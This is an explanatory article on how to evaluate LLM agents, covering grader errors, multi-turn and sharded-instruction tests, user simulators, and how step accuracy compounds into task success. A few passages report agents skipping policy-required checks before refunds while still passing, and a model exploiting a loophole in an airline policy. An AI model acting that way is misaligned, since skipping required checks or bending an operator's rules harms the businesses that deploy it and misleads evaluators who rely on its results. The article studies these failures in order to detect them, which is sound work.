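Skipped checks are harder to see. *PolicyGuide* (2026) examined each call that changed the database in one agent's passing runs on customer-service tasks. In 25.4% of these calls for the airline and 47.6% for the shop, the agent hadn't first looked up something the policy required. If a customer is eligible for a refund, the database looks the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility. To catch the skipped check while still grading results, a designer can add a task in which the customer isn't eligible, so that skipping the check leads to a wrong refund. This works only for checks the designer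 thinks of, and each needs its own task, so it's simpler to look for the missing call in the trajectory.

Some runs pass by luck. In an example from *PolicyGuard* (2026), an agent tried to pay a $192 fare difference with a gift card that had too little money on it. The payment failed, so the database didn't change, and the run passed because the task called for no change. Cao and colleagues found runs in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to carry out the action, and the run passed.

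Coding agents raise the separate question of whether a messy process is a fault at all. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,136 runs in which an agent's fix for a software bug passed the tests. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. These runs scored below a cutoff for orderly work, often because the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress or didn't verify the fix. The label doesn't mean that the agent broke a rule or that the fix is bad, and someone who only wants the bug fixed has no reason to reject it. Sahoo and colleagues worry that trial and error becomes dangerous when tests are expensive or actions are irreversible. That is a good reason to examine the agent's process in those settings, but a weak reason to fail a bug-fixing run that passed its tests.

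### Correct solutions that fail

Graders also reject good work. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts read 112 runs from τ²-bench and compare their own verdicts with the official ones. The experts disagreed with 11 of the official verdicts, and in eight of those cases the agent had done the task but the grader had marked the run as a failure.

In one of the eight, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and know the total cost of the other upcoming flights. The agent made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the correct state. Two reservations remained, at $402 and $306, so the agent told the customer the total was $708. The grader failed the run because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that wrongly included the reservations the customer was cancelling.

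The other three disagreements were bad runs that passed. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without processing either return. The run passed because the expected final database was the same as the starting one.

Sometimes the agent's solution is better than the reference. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better outcome than the designers had planned. The customer would be pleased, but an airline might prefer an agent that doesn't look for loopholes, so whether the agent should pass depends on whose interests the evaluation puts first.

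Errors like these can distort a whole benchmark. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the score rose to 95%. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench airline uses only 26 of the original 50 tasks, leaving out those with problems such as wrong answer keys, keys that contradict the airline's policy, and unclear instructions.

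Developers find these errors by reading runs, including the steps that a result-based grader ignores. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. Checking 496 runs from four benchmarks took Vaghasiya and colleagues 89 hours of expert time, about eleven minutes per run.

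## The case for testing the whole conversation

An agent can pass a separate test of every turn and still fail its user, because a mistake in one turn may do no harm until a later one. In an example Chase outlines, a coding agent saves a wrong assumption to memory in turn 6, which leads it to write faulty code in turn 11.

Suppose in turn 6 the user asks the agent to fix a date that displays wrongly. The agent finds that the file stores times in UTC, corrects the display, and writes in its memory file that the whole project stores times in UTC. But the orders table uses New York time. Turns 7 to 10 have nothing to do with dates and go well. In turn 11, the user asks for a report of sales per day. The agent reads its memory and converts the order times from UTC, so orders from just after midnight count towards the previous day.

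Smaller tests would probably miss this:

- A single-step test of the decision in turn 11 passes, because converting from UTC is the right choice for a model that has read the note.
- A full-turn test of turn 6 passes, because the date now displays correctly. The grader would have to check every claim in the memory file to notice the problem.
- A full-turn test of the sales report that starts with an empty memory file passes, because the agent looks at the table and sees which time zone it uses.

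The agent fails a test that runs from turn 6 to turn 11, because in that test it both writes the note and relies on it. Once a developer has a recording of the bad conversation, smaller tests can reproduce parts of it. For example, a full-turn test could start from the saved memory file and compare the report with the correct sales figures. But the developer has to know about the failure first, and a multi-turn test can reveal it before a user complains.

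Other failures depend on an earlier message even when no memory file is involved. In an example from Microsoft's *Evaluate multi-turn conversations*, a guide for developers, a user gives an employee ID in the first message and asks about remaining leave in the second. The agent then asks for the ID, which would be reasonable if the user hadn't already given it.

Agents can also break things that worked earlier. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 programming tasks whose requirements grew over eight turns. Depending on the model, behaviour that had been correct broke in 40% to 73% of the tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. GPT-4o did better than DeepSeek-V3 in the first turn but had the lower pass rate by the eighth (72.4% versus 75.8%), so anyone testing only the first turn would have picked the wrong model. Both models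 are old, but the method would work just as well on new ones.

Evidence that agents get worse as conversations go on is often hard to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real series of questions from patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, but the follow-up questions may have been harder. *SAGE* (2025) reports that the vast majority of a sales agent's errors came after the first turn, but so do most turns. To find out whether the conversation itself lowers performance, researchers have to give a model the same task in one message and split across several.

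### The same task in one message or several

Laban et al. (2025) did this on a large scale in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the overall goal, and each later shard adds one detail. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

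One of the instructions is a school maths problem about how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions the rate, the target and the melting in separate messages. An assistant that answers as soon as it knows the rate and the target will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because melting cuts Jay's net rate to 12 an hour.

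Each model received every task in three forms:

- **Full:** the original instruction in one message.
- **Concatenated:** all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** at most one piece per turn. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and wording it to fit the conversation.

The concatenated form is the control. If splitting the task had lost information or made it confusing, models would also do badly on this form.

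The tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. The experiment tested fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the strongest available. It ran each instruction ten times in each form, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

Models scored 95.1% as well on the concatenated form as on the full one. Their scores on the sharded form were on average 39% lower than on the full one, and every model did worse on every task. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Scores fell even though the scoring favored the sharded form, where a model could try again after each new piece and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct answer.

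Laban and Hayashi then divided the drop into lost ability and lost reliability. They defined a model's *aptitude* on each instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, or what it can do on a good run, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. From the full to the sharded form, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models do worse in long conversations mostly because they become less reliable.

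Aptitude and unreliability are not cleanly separated, because four of the six tasks score every answer either 100 or 0. If a model solves one of these instructions in eight runs out of ten and another in three out of ten, both get an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. So the finding means that a model can usually still solve the task on a good run, but good runs may have become much rarer. One run of a multi-turn test is therefore weak evidence for a developer. Turning off the model's randomness helps little in multi-turn tests. It cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on full instructions but left it at about 30 on sharded ones, because a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

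When Laban and Hayashi looked for causes, they found that models often answered before they had all the information and then built on their own wrong answers. Models also paid too much attention to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 on the sharded form, 76.6 when a final message restated all the pieces, and 90.9 when one message gave all the pieces at the start.

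Models get into trouble when a later message changes what the earlier answer should have been, not simply because there are more turns. Splitting an instruction into two pieces hurt GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about as much as splitting it into eight. Neither model did worse on a translation task that revealed two new sentences per turn, because each new sentence could be translated without changing the earlier translations.

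The experiment tested models that write answers rather than agents that carry out long series of actions. An agent may cope better because it can look up some of the missing details, but its early guesses can do more harm. If the scheduling assistant books a room for Priya's meeting before the user mentions that she works from home, it has to cancel the room and send her a second email.

### Results on newer models

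The 39% figure describes models from 2025 and earlier. In February 2026, *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* used the same benchmark and found that a newer reasoning model, DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking, still did much worse when information arrived in pieces. The paper attributes this to users' unclear intentions rather than to multi-turn conversation itself, and proposes rewriting the scattered messages as one explicit instruction.

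*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), a larger follow-up, found a smaller drop with a different cause. It split 750 questions, each requiring several facts to answer, across the turns of a conversation. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, answered the original and split versions using seven document-search methods. Answers were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their words matched the correct answer. The average score fell from 43.6 for the original question to 38.5 for the conversation, a drop of 11.7%, and unreliability rose by 47%.

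Handa and Azad used the same three forms as Laban and Hayashi, but their control gave a very different result. Averaged over the seven search methods, putting the reworded pieces into one message lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading those pieces over several turns raised them by 0.6. The rewording made searches worse, especially for a simple keyword method, while the conversation gave the system more chances to search and answer. The models had some trouble using what they found. When both the original question and the conversation found all the relevant passages, the conversation still scored 11.6 points lower.

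Models also differed more from one another than in 2025. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points in conversation. Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model from Google, lost only 0.7 points, although its unreliability nearly doubled. Developers can also train models to handle split instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) aims to do this with a method tried on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

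None of these follow-ups includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't safe to assume either that a current agent loses 39% or that it loses nothing. A team can measure the loss on its own tasks, but it should include the concatenated form. Otherwise, it may mistake a search tool that can't handle casual wording for a model that forgets what the user said.

### Three ways to supply the user's side

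The simplest method is a fixed script. In Chase's test, the user mentions preferring Python to JavaScript, then asks for an example and then for a script. The agent should use Python both times. In Microsoft's script, an employee orders a laptop with 32 GB of memory and then changes it to 64 GB. A check on one turn requires the first order to specify 32 GB, and a check on the whole conversation requires the final order to specify 64 GB.

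A script sends the same user messages every time, so it is good for comparing two versions of an agent and for checking whether the agent remembers a particular fact. But it contains no reply to a question its writer didn't expect. If the scheduling assistant asks which Priya the user means, the next scripted message probably won't answer the question.

Chase suggests failing the test as soon as the agent leaves the expected path, but this can penalise a good agent. If an assistant books Priya at 10:00 instead of 8:30, the scripted complaint about the early start no longer fits, but the assistant has done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to record no result for that run. A better script would have the user say "never book anything before nine", which makes sense whatever time the assistant chose.

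A user simulator can handle both the unexpected question and the 10:00 booking. The developer gives it a goal, some facts and perhaps a personality, and can then test whether an agent asks good questions, recovers from misunderstandings and finishes a task in a way that nobody planned. But a run may now fail because of a mistake by the simulator rather than the agent.

The third method, which Moreira recommends, is N-1 testing. The developer takes a conversation from the live product, keeps everything before the last turn, and lets the agent produce only that turn. This avoids the build-up of errors in fully simulated conversations, where one odd message leads to an odd reply. The history also includes real users' wording, changes of mind and half-finished requests. Strictly speaking, N-1 testing is a full-turn evaluation with a long history, because only one turn runs freely.

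In the UTC example, a test cut just before turn 11 would show whether the agent relies on its note or checks the table, if the developer restores the memory file and the database as well as the messages. It would not show whether a new version of the agent would have written the note, because the test reuses the old version's first ten turns. It also can't show how the user would react to the new reply. A team can't use this method before launch, because it requires real conversations.

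All three methods take more work than full-turn tests, and a failure is harder to trace because it could have started in any of the turns. Moreira advises teams to add multi-turn tests only after their full-turn tests are solid, and Microsoft also recommends starting with single turns. That order makes sense for an agent that mostly handles separate requests, but if an agent keeps a memory file, waiting leaves one of its main features untested.

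### When the simulated user is at fault

The main objection to multi-turn evaluation is that most of it depends on simulated users, which make mistakes and don't behave like real people. Fixing their mistakes doesn't make them behave more like real people.

A simulator makes a mistake when it departs from its instructions. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) tested simulators on 500 tasks in which the user had to follow a set procedure. With an ordinary simulator, 137 tasks failed. The agent chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, so the simulator caused nearly all the failures. It often skipped a step, did things in the wrong order or gave up on the first option too soon. A more careful simulation method reduced the failures to 34.

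Some of these simulator mistakes look like the agent's. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents that answer questions from patient records, 41.8% of the simulator errors that forced a rerun were missing details, and 19.5% were conversations that the simulator ended too early. If a simulated user forgets to say that Tom's meeting should be on Thursday, the scheduling assistant may book Wednesday, and a grader that checks only the calendar will fail the assistant.

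Other benchmarks report much lower error rates. People who checked 194 conversations from *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found four in which the simulator's behavior could have made even a perfect agent fail. Laban and Hayashi found that errors in their simulation put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the conversations they checked. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), the simulator broke the rules of the exchange in 4 of 50 tasks, and in none after the developers specified when it should act and when it should hand back to the agent. Careful instructions can therefore prevent many of these mistakes, though a long procedure leaves more room for them.

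### How simulated users differ from people

Even a simulator that follows its instructions perfectly may be easier for an agent to deal with than a person would be. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

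This may be because simulators write differently from people. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Simulators were also more polite, complained less and tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once. A real customer might just ask for help with a return and wait for questions. Laban and Hayashi found that models struggle when information arrives gradually. A simulator that gives all the details in its first message removes that difficulty, which makes a multi-turn test close to a full-turn one.

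*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated users can be lower or higher than its rate with real ones. The study used 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, sorted by how often a GPT-4o agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. The first gap is probably exaggerated, because some tasks fail all five times by bad luck, and the agent would do better on them in a second round even with the same simulator. Luck is a weaker explanation for the second gap.

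The simulators also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated results matched the second group's less closely.

Seshadri and colleagues read 90 failed conversations, 45 with simulated users and 45 with people, to see who was at fault. Their answer is the most important result for a developer trying to find where an agent fails.

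| Who caused the failure | With people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| The agent | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| Both of them | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Something else | 2.2% | 8.9% |

When people played the user, the user caused most of the failures, for example by misunderstanding the agent or doing only part of the task. A team that tests only with simulators would see fewer of these misunderstandings, some of which the agent could prevent by asking a question or confirming a detail. However, the participants were acting out somebody else's shopping problem. People returning their own shoes are less likely to forget which pair they want to return, so users may cause a smaller share of failures in real life.

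Defenders of simulators reply that developers mostly want to know which of two agents is better, and that a simulator can rank them correctly even if its absolute scores are inaccurate. In *OmniaBench* (2026), three agents ranked in the same order with each of three simulators. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found that changing the simulator's model barely affected the scores of an agent running on GPT-5.5, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on the paper's two measures. But Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the user.

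Agreement between simulators is weak evidence because they are all language models and may share the same tendencies. A better test would be to have people use several agents and check whether the resulting ranking matches the simulated one. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Seshadri and colleagues could do this, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators valuable for quick, repeatable comparisons. They recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators, then a smaller set with people, and reporting whether the ranking holds.

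The alternative, making simulators more human, has proved difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to imitate habits they had seen in people, it became more realistic in some ways, but the agent's success rates moved further from the human ones. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found the same problem when they compared several simulators with 483 human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite playing the user, a method that invents detailed personalities made the messages harder to tell from a person's, but the agent's success rate was 34 points away from the human result, compared with 21 points for the same model with no personality. The paper's own method, which learns from recorded conversations, reduced the gap to 12 points with that model but did no better than the plain simulator with GPT-5.4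 Mini.

So a simulated success rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent will succeed with customers. Simulators are more useful for finding faults that don't depend on the user's manner. The false note about UTC would ruin the sales report whether the user was polite or rude. When a simulated conversation fails, the developer should first read the simulated user's messages and ask whether a perfect agent could have succeeded with what the user gave it.

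### Scoring progress through a conversation

When a long conversation gets only a single pass or fail, a developer has to search many turns to find where the agent failed. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) measures progress after every turn to narrow the search.

In the first stage, GPT-4.1 plays the user twice for each task, once as an expert who gives clear information and once as a non-expert. Everything else stays the same, so the developer can see how much the result depends on the user.

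In the second stage, a model judge works through a list of *grading notes*, which are short statements of what the agent should do, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The agent's progress after turn *t*, written *p*(*t*), is the share of notes it has met by then. Chong and colleagues turn this into two scores. One is the area under the curve of *p*(*t*), or AUC, which is higher when the agent makes progress early. The other is progress per turn, or PPT:

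PPT = *p*(*T*) / *T*

where *T* is the number of turns the agent needed to reach its final level of progress.

Suppose two agents each meet five notes in five turns. The first meets four notes in the first turn and the last in the fifth, while the second meets one note per turn. Both have a PPT of 0.2. If straight lines join the points, the area is 3.7 for the first agent and 2.5 for the second.

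These scores show differences that the final result doesn't. On the easier airline tasks from τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 met every note in its best run with both kinds of user. But its best PPT averaged 0.80 with experts and 0.50 with non-experts, because non-experts needed more turns. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no agent can act on information that the user hasn't given yet, so comparing two agents with the same kind of user is more useful.

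AUC can also reward the bad habit of acting before asking questions. In one task about finding a reminder, Mistral Nemo and GPT-5 had the same PPT, but Mistral Nemo had an AUC of 0.88 and GPT-5 only 0.61. Mistral Nemo called its tools immediately and asked questions afterwards, while GPT-5 asked first. Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that asking first is often wiser. Chong and colleagues recommend PPT when early progress doesn't matter, but neither score gives an agent credit for waiting until it knows enough to act.

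Two other choices limit what the method can find. AUC assumes that an agent never undoes a note it has already met, but *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* describes conversations that failed because earlier work was undone. Both scores also use the best of up to 20 runs per task, which hides inconsistency between runs, the biggest problem that Laban and Hayashi found. Chong and colleagues also report average progress, which fell from 0.95 with experts to 0.82 with non-experts for GPT-4.1 on the same airline tasks.

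The third stage looks for causes. The judge grades each note several times and explains its verdicts. A language model then describes what went wrong with the notes that the agent missed or the judge graded inconsistently, and groups similar errors. In one airline run, the agent never made the booking because it invented a total price of $2,613, which was higher than the real one. Chong and colleagues trace three further errors to that invented price. When they added the errors they found to the agent's instructions, its scores rose by up to 8–10%.

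This works best when the error and its effect are close together, as they were with the invented price. In the UTC conversation, the agent would meet every note up to turn 10 and miss one in turn 11. A developer looking at the curve would start with turn 11, although the agent wrote the false note five turns earlier.

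## Whether good single steps add up to a finished task

Suppose single-step tests show that an agent makes the right decision 99% of the time. A developer would like to work out from this how often the agent will finish a whole task. If the task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before it, and any error ruins the task, then

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). One that gets 95% right would finish a 20-step task 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

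Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest task that an agent can finish with probability *s*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has the same chance at about 138 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the task length, but a single-step test with 100 samples would barely show the improvement, since either agent could easily get a perfect score.

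The formula assumes that the agent never corrects itself and that its error rate stays the same throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration. Real agents violate both, with opposite effects on the result.

### Errors that the agent repairs

When the scheduling assistant repairs a premature booking, the formula still counts the run as a failure.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding the step that caused a failure, measured how often agents make such repairs. Three annotators went through 50 failed runs with 1,373 steps, and counted a step as wrong only if all three agreed and could cite evidence. They found 381 errors, or about eight per run. Each run had one decisive error, which the benchmarks had already labelled. Agents later repaired 61.9% of the other 331 errors. Another 31.4% persisted to the end of the run, and the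 remaining 6.6% went unrepaired but did no harm. In one harmless case, an agent miscounted four search results as two, but nothing it did later depended on the number.

The formula can allow for repairs. If an error occurs with probability *q* and the agent repairs it with probability *r*, each step leaves the task intact with probability

1 − *q*(1 − *r*)

With *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.62, a 20-step task succeeds with probability (1 − 0.05 × 0.38)²⁰ ≈ 0.68, nearly twice the 0.36 given by the simple formula (1 − *q*)²⁰.

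This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the value of *r* comes only from failed runs. A larger share of errors is probably repaired in successful runs, but the 62% excludes decisive errors, and including them lowers it to 54%. The annotators agreed only moderately on which steps were wrong, and less on what became of the errors.

A larger study, *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), includes successful runs. It covers 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that use computers and websites. The agents repaired 52% of the errors, which would put the 20-step success rate at about 0.61. But the repair rate varied from 46% to 66% among three models doing desktop tasks, and was only 33% for a GPT-5 web agent. The web agent's logs had no screenshots, which might have shown more repairs. Because repair rates vary this much, a developer can't assume that another agent's value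 of *r* applies to their own.

Repairing errors also doesn't guarantee success. Agents that repaired every error in a run completed 60.0% of their tasks. Those that repaired only some completed 18.0%, slightly fewer than the 20.6% for those that repaired none. This may be because the partly repaired runs involved harder tasks, since a run with only some errors repaired must contain at least two, while a run with no repairs may contain just one. Agents also sometimes completed a task despite leaving an error unrepaired.

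*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) allows for this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has probability *q* of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run recovers with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, or otherwise stays contaminated.

With the paper's illustrative values of *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, an agent that never recovers has an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without failing. This rises to 44% if a contaminated run has a 10% chance of recovering at each step, and to 77% if it has a 50% chance. Some runs that get through still contain an error at the end, so the share of correct results is lower.

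All three agents in this example would get the same score on single-step tests with clean histories, because they make new errors at the same rate. To tell them apart, a developer could start some tests from histories that end in a mistake and check whether the agent notices it.

### Tasks that are not equally hard

The simple formula is also too pessimistic when *p* is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right in half of its tasks and 90% in the other half. Its average is 94.5%, so the formula predicts that it will finish 32% of 20-step tasks. It will actually finish 82% of the easy ones and 12% of the hard ones, or 47% overall.

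This effect has complicated a debate about whether agents become more or less reliable as a task goes on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plots an agent's success rate against the time a skilled person needs for each task. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has roughly the same risk of failing in every minute of that time. This is the continuous version of *p*ⁿ, and it gives each agent a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

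A curve of success against task length can't establish that. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. For the agent above, the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks. It finishes 63% of 10-step tasks, so if every task were equally risky, it should finish 0.63², or about 39%, of 20-step tasks. It finishes 47% because the easy tasks account for most of the successes at the longer length. A risk that fell during each task could also produce that 47%.

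Running each task twice can show whether the risk of failure at each step rises within tasks. The same agent has a 47% chance of succeeding in both of two runs of a 10-step task, which equals its chance of succeeding in one run of a 20-step task. The two figures match whenever the risk is constant within each task and the longer tasks have the same mixture of difficulty. If the success rate on 20-step tasks is lower than the chance of succeeding in both 10-step runs, the risk is rising within tasks.

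However, this comparison works only if the first ten steps of a 20-step task are as hard as a 10-step task. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments that gave two open reasoning models shorter and longer versions of the same task. In every experiment, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A developer who measures the error rate on a short task may therefore underestimate it for the same steps in a longer one.

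### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in the history make later steps worse, using a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each message then names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. A step counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

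All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right almost every time. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth message without a mistake. An agent with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have about a 50% chance of reaching the sixty-ninth. Accuracy on individual steps fell as the conversation went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the history was long or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the hundredth message. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, stayed nearly perfect. But these models also became less accurate as the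 share of wrong answers increased. Since the length of the history hadn't changed, the wrong answers must have caused that decline.

The result was different for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Qwen3 models with this mode switched on were equally accurate at the hundredth message no matter how many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step didn't have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models' training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or that the software may help by removing their earlier reasoning from the history. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers.

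Most current agents run on reasoning models, so this particular problem may now be much smaller, but past errors can still cause harm. A model doing sums can ignore its earlier answers and work from the list of numbers, while a coding agent that reads a false note about time zones may have no reason to check it.

Evidence from agents with tools is harder to interpret. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an early coding agent running on GPT-4 eventually succeeded at 90.5% of its edits, but at only 57.2% after an edit had failed. The failed edit may have confused the agent, or the edit may have been difficult. Sinha and colleagues also read labelled failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled the pattern in their experiment. They had no comparison to show whether the earlier errors caused the later ones.

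*The Cost of Failure* (2026) tested the effect of the history itself by resuming matched runs from the same situation with the same number of actions left. In these tests, run in a simulated household called ALFWorld, a record of failed actions lowered later success. Gumaan traced a similar effect in small models to the wording of the failed call rather than the error message that followed it.

Errors that the agent has corrected may help it later. Duan and colleagues found that recovering from one error was associated with recovering from later errors of the same type. Sinha and colleagues' artificial histories contained wrong answers that nobody had pointed out or fixed, whereas an agent whose calendar booking is rejected can see that something is wrong. A log with three repaired errors may therefore be a better sign than a log with one unnoticed error.

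### Recorded steps and live tasks

Benchmarks for agents that use phones and websites are a practical way to test how well step scores predict success. Many contain recordings of tasks done correctly, usually by people. At each step, the agent sees the recorded history and must choose the recorded action. Researchers can then run the same agent on live apps and count how many tasks it finishes.

*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for several small models on both recorded steps from the AndroidControl benchmark and live tasks from the AndroidWorld benchmark.

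| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Live tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2% | 16.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 72.5% | 33.0% |
| UI-S1-7B | 68.2% | 34.0% |

Compounding errors can't explain these differences. The formula *p*ⁿ fits AgentCPM-GUI-8B if the average task takes about five steps. At five steps, it predicts that UI-TARS-7B will finish 21% of tasks and UI-S1-7B 15%. UI-S1-7B actually finished the most tasks of the three, although it had the lowest step score.

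Across the agents that Lu and colleagues compared, the step score on AndroidControl accounted for 47% of the variation in live success (R² = 0.470), and the step score on GUI Odyssey, another set of recordings, accounted for 40%.

A test that kept the agent's own actions and reasoning in the history, instead of replacing them with the recorded ones, did much better, with an R² of 0.934. It still uses recorded screens, and it stops the first time the agent's action differs from the recorded one. The score combines how far the agent gets and how many tasks it completes.

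This is good evidence for testing agents on histories they produced themselves, but the test also changes the scoring. It measures how long an agent can go without a mismatch, which is closer to finishing a task than an average over separate steps, so some of the improvement may come from that change. Lu and colleagues also trained UI-S1-7B with a procedure much like the test, and the comparison covers only a few agents.

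*GUI-Libra* reports a stronger relationship between scores on recorded steps and live success when comparing versions of its own models saved during training. The correlation was 0.76 overall, 0.89 when a training penalty kept each model close to its starting version, and 0.63 without the penalty. Step scores were much less informative when comparing unrelated agents. GUI-Libra-3B matched 57.3% of recorded steps, and GPT-4o, which had a second model to help it locate buttons, matched 57.0%. On live tasks, GUI-Libra-3B succeeded 25.2% of the time and GPT-4o 42.6%.

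The paper also proves a theorem about when recorded steps can guarantee live success. It assumes that a run fails only if the agent takes at least one invalid action, and that the recordings include every situation the agent might reach. Then

P(success) ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × *e*

where *H* is the maximum number of steps and *e* is the share of recorded situations in which the agent chooses an invalid action. *C* measures how different the live situations are from the recorded ones: if the agent meets some situation five times as often in live runs as in the recordings, *C* is at least 5.

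With 20 steps, an error rate of 1% and no mismatch (*C* = 1), the agent must succeed at least 80% of the time. If *C* is 5, this guaranteed minimum drops to zero, though the agent may still do well.

Developers rarely know *C*, and they can't get *e* from exact matching, because it counts valid alternatives as errors. The recordings can also be wrong. *GUI-Libra* reports that about 20% of the steps in the original AndroidControl data had mistakes in the action or its screen position, so an agent that made no errors would still be marked wrong on many steps.

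Some benchmarks pass a task only if the agent matches every recorded step. This tends to underestimate live success, because an agent fails if it takes a different valid route or makes a mistake and corrects it. *UItron* (2025) found that models tested on Chinese phone apps consistently did better live than on recordings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose success rate was 12% on recordings and 36% live. So on the same recordings, an agent's average step score can be far above its live success rate while its task score is far below it.

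### What a step score can predict

A step score can set an upper limit on the success rate when a task depends on one decision the agent can't undo. If every way of finishing a task includes a payment, and the agent sends the money to the wrong account 30% of the time, it can't finish more than 70% of those tasks, however well it does everything else. The limit holds as long as the frozen histories resemble what the agent encounters in live runs.

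Step scores are also useful for comparing two similar versions of one agent, as the correlations in *GUI-Libra* suggest. They are a poor way to choose between unrelated agents, and none of the formulas above can reliably estimate a success rate from an average step score.

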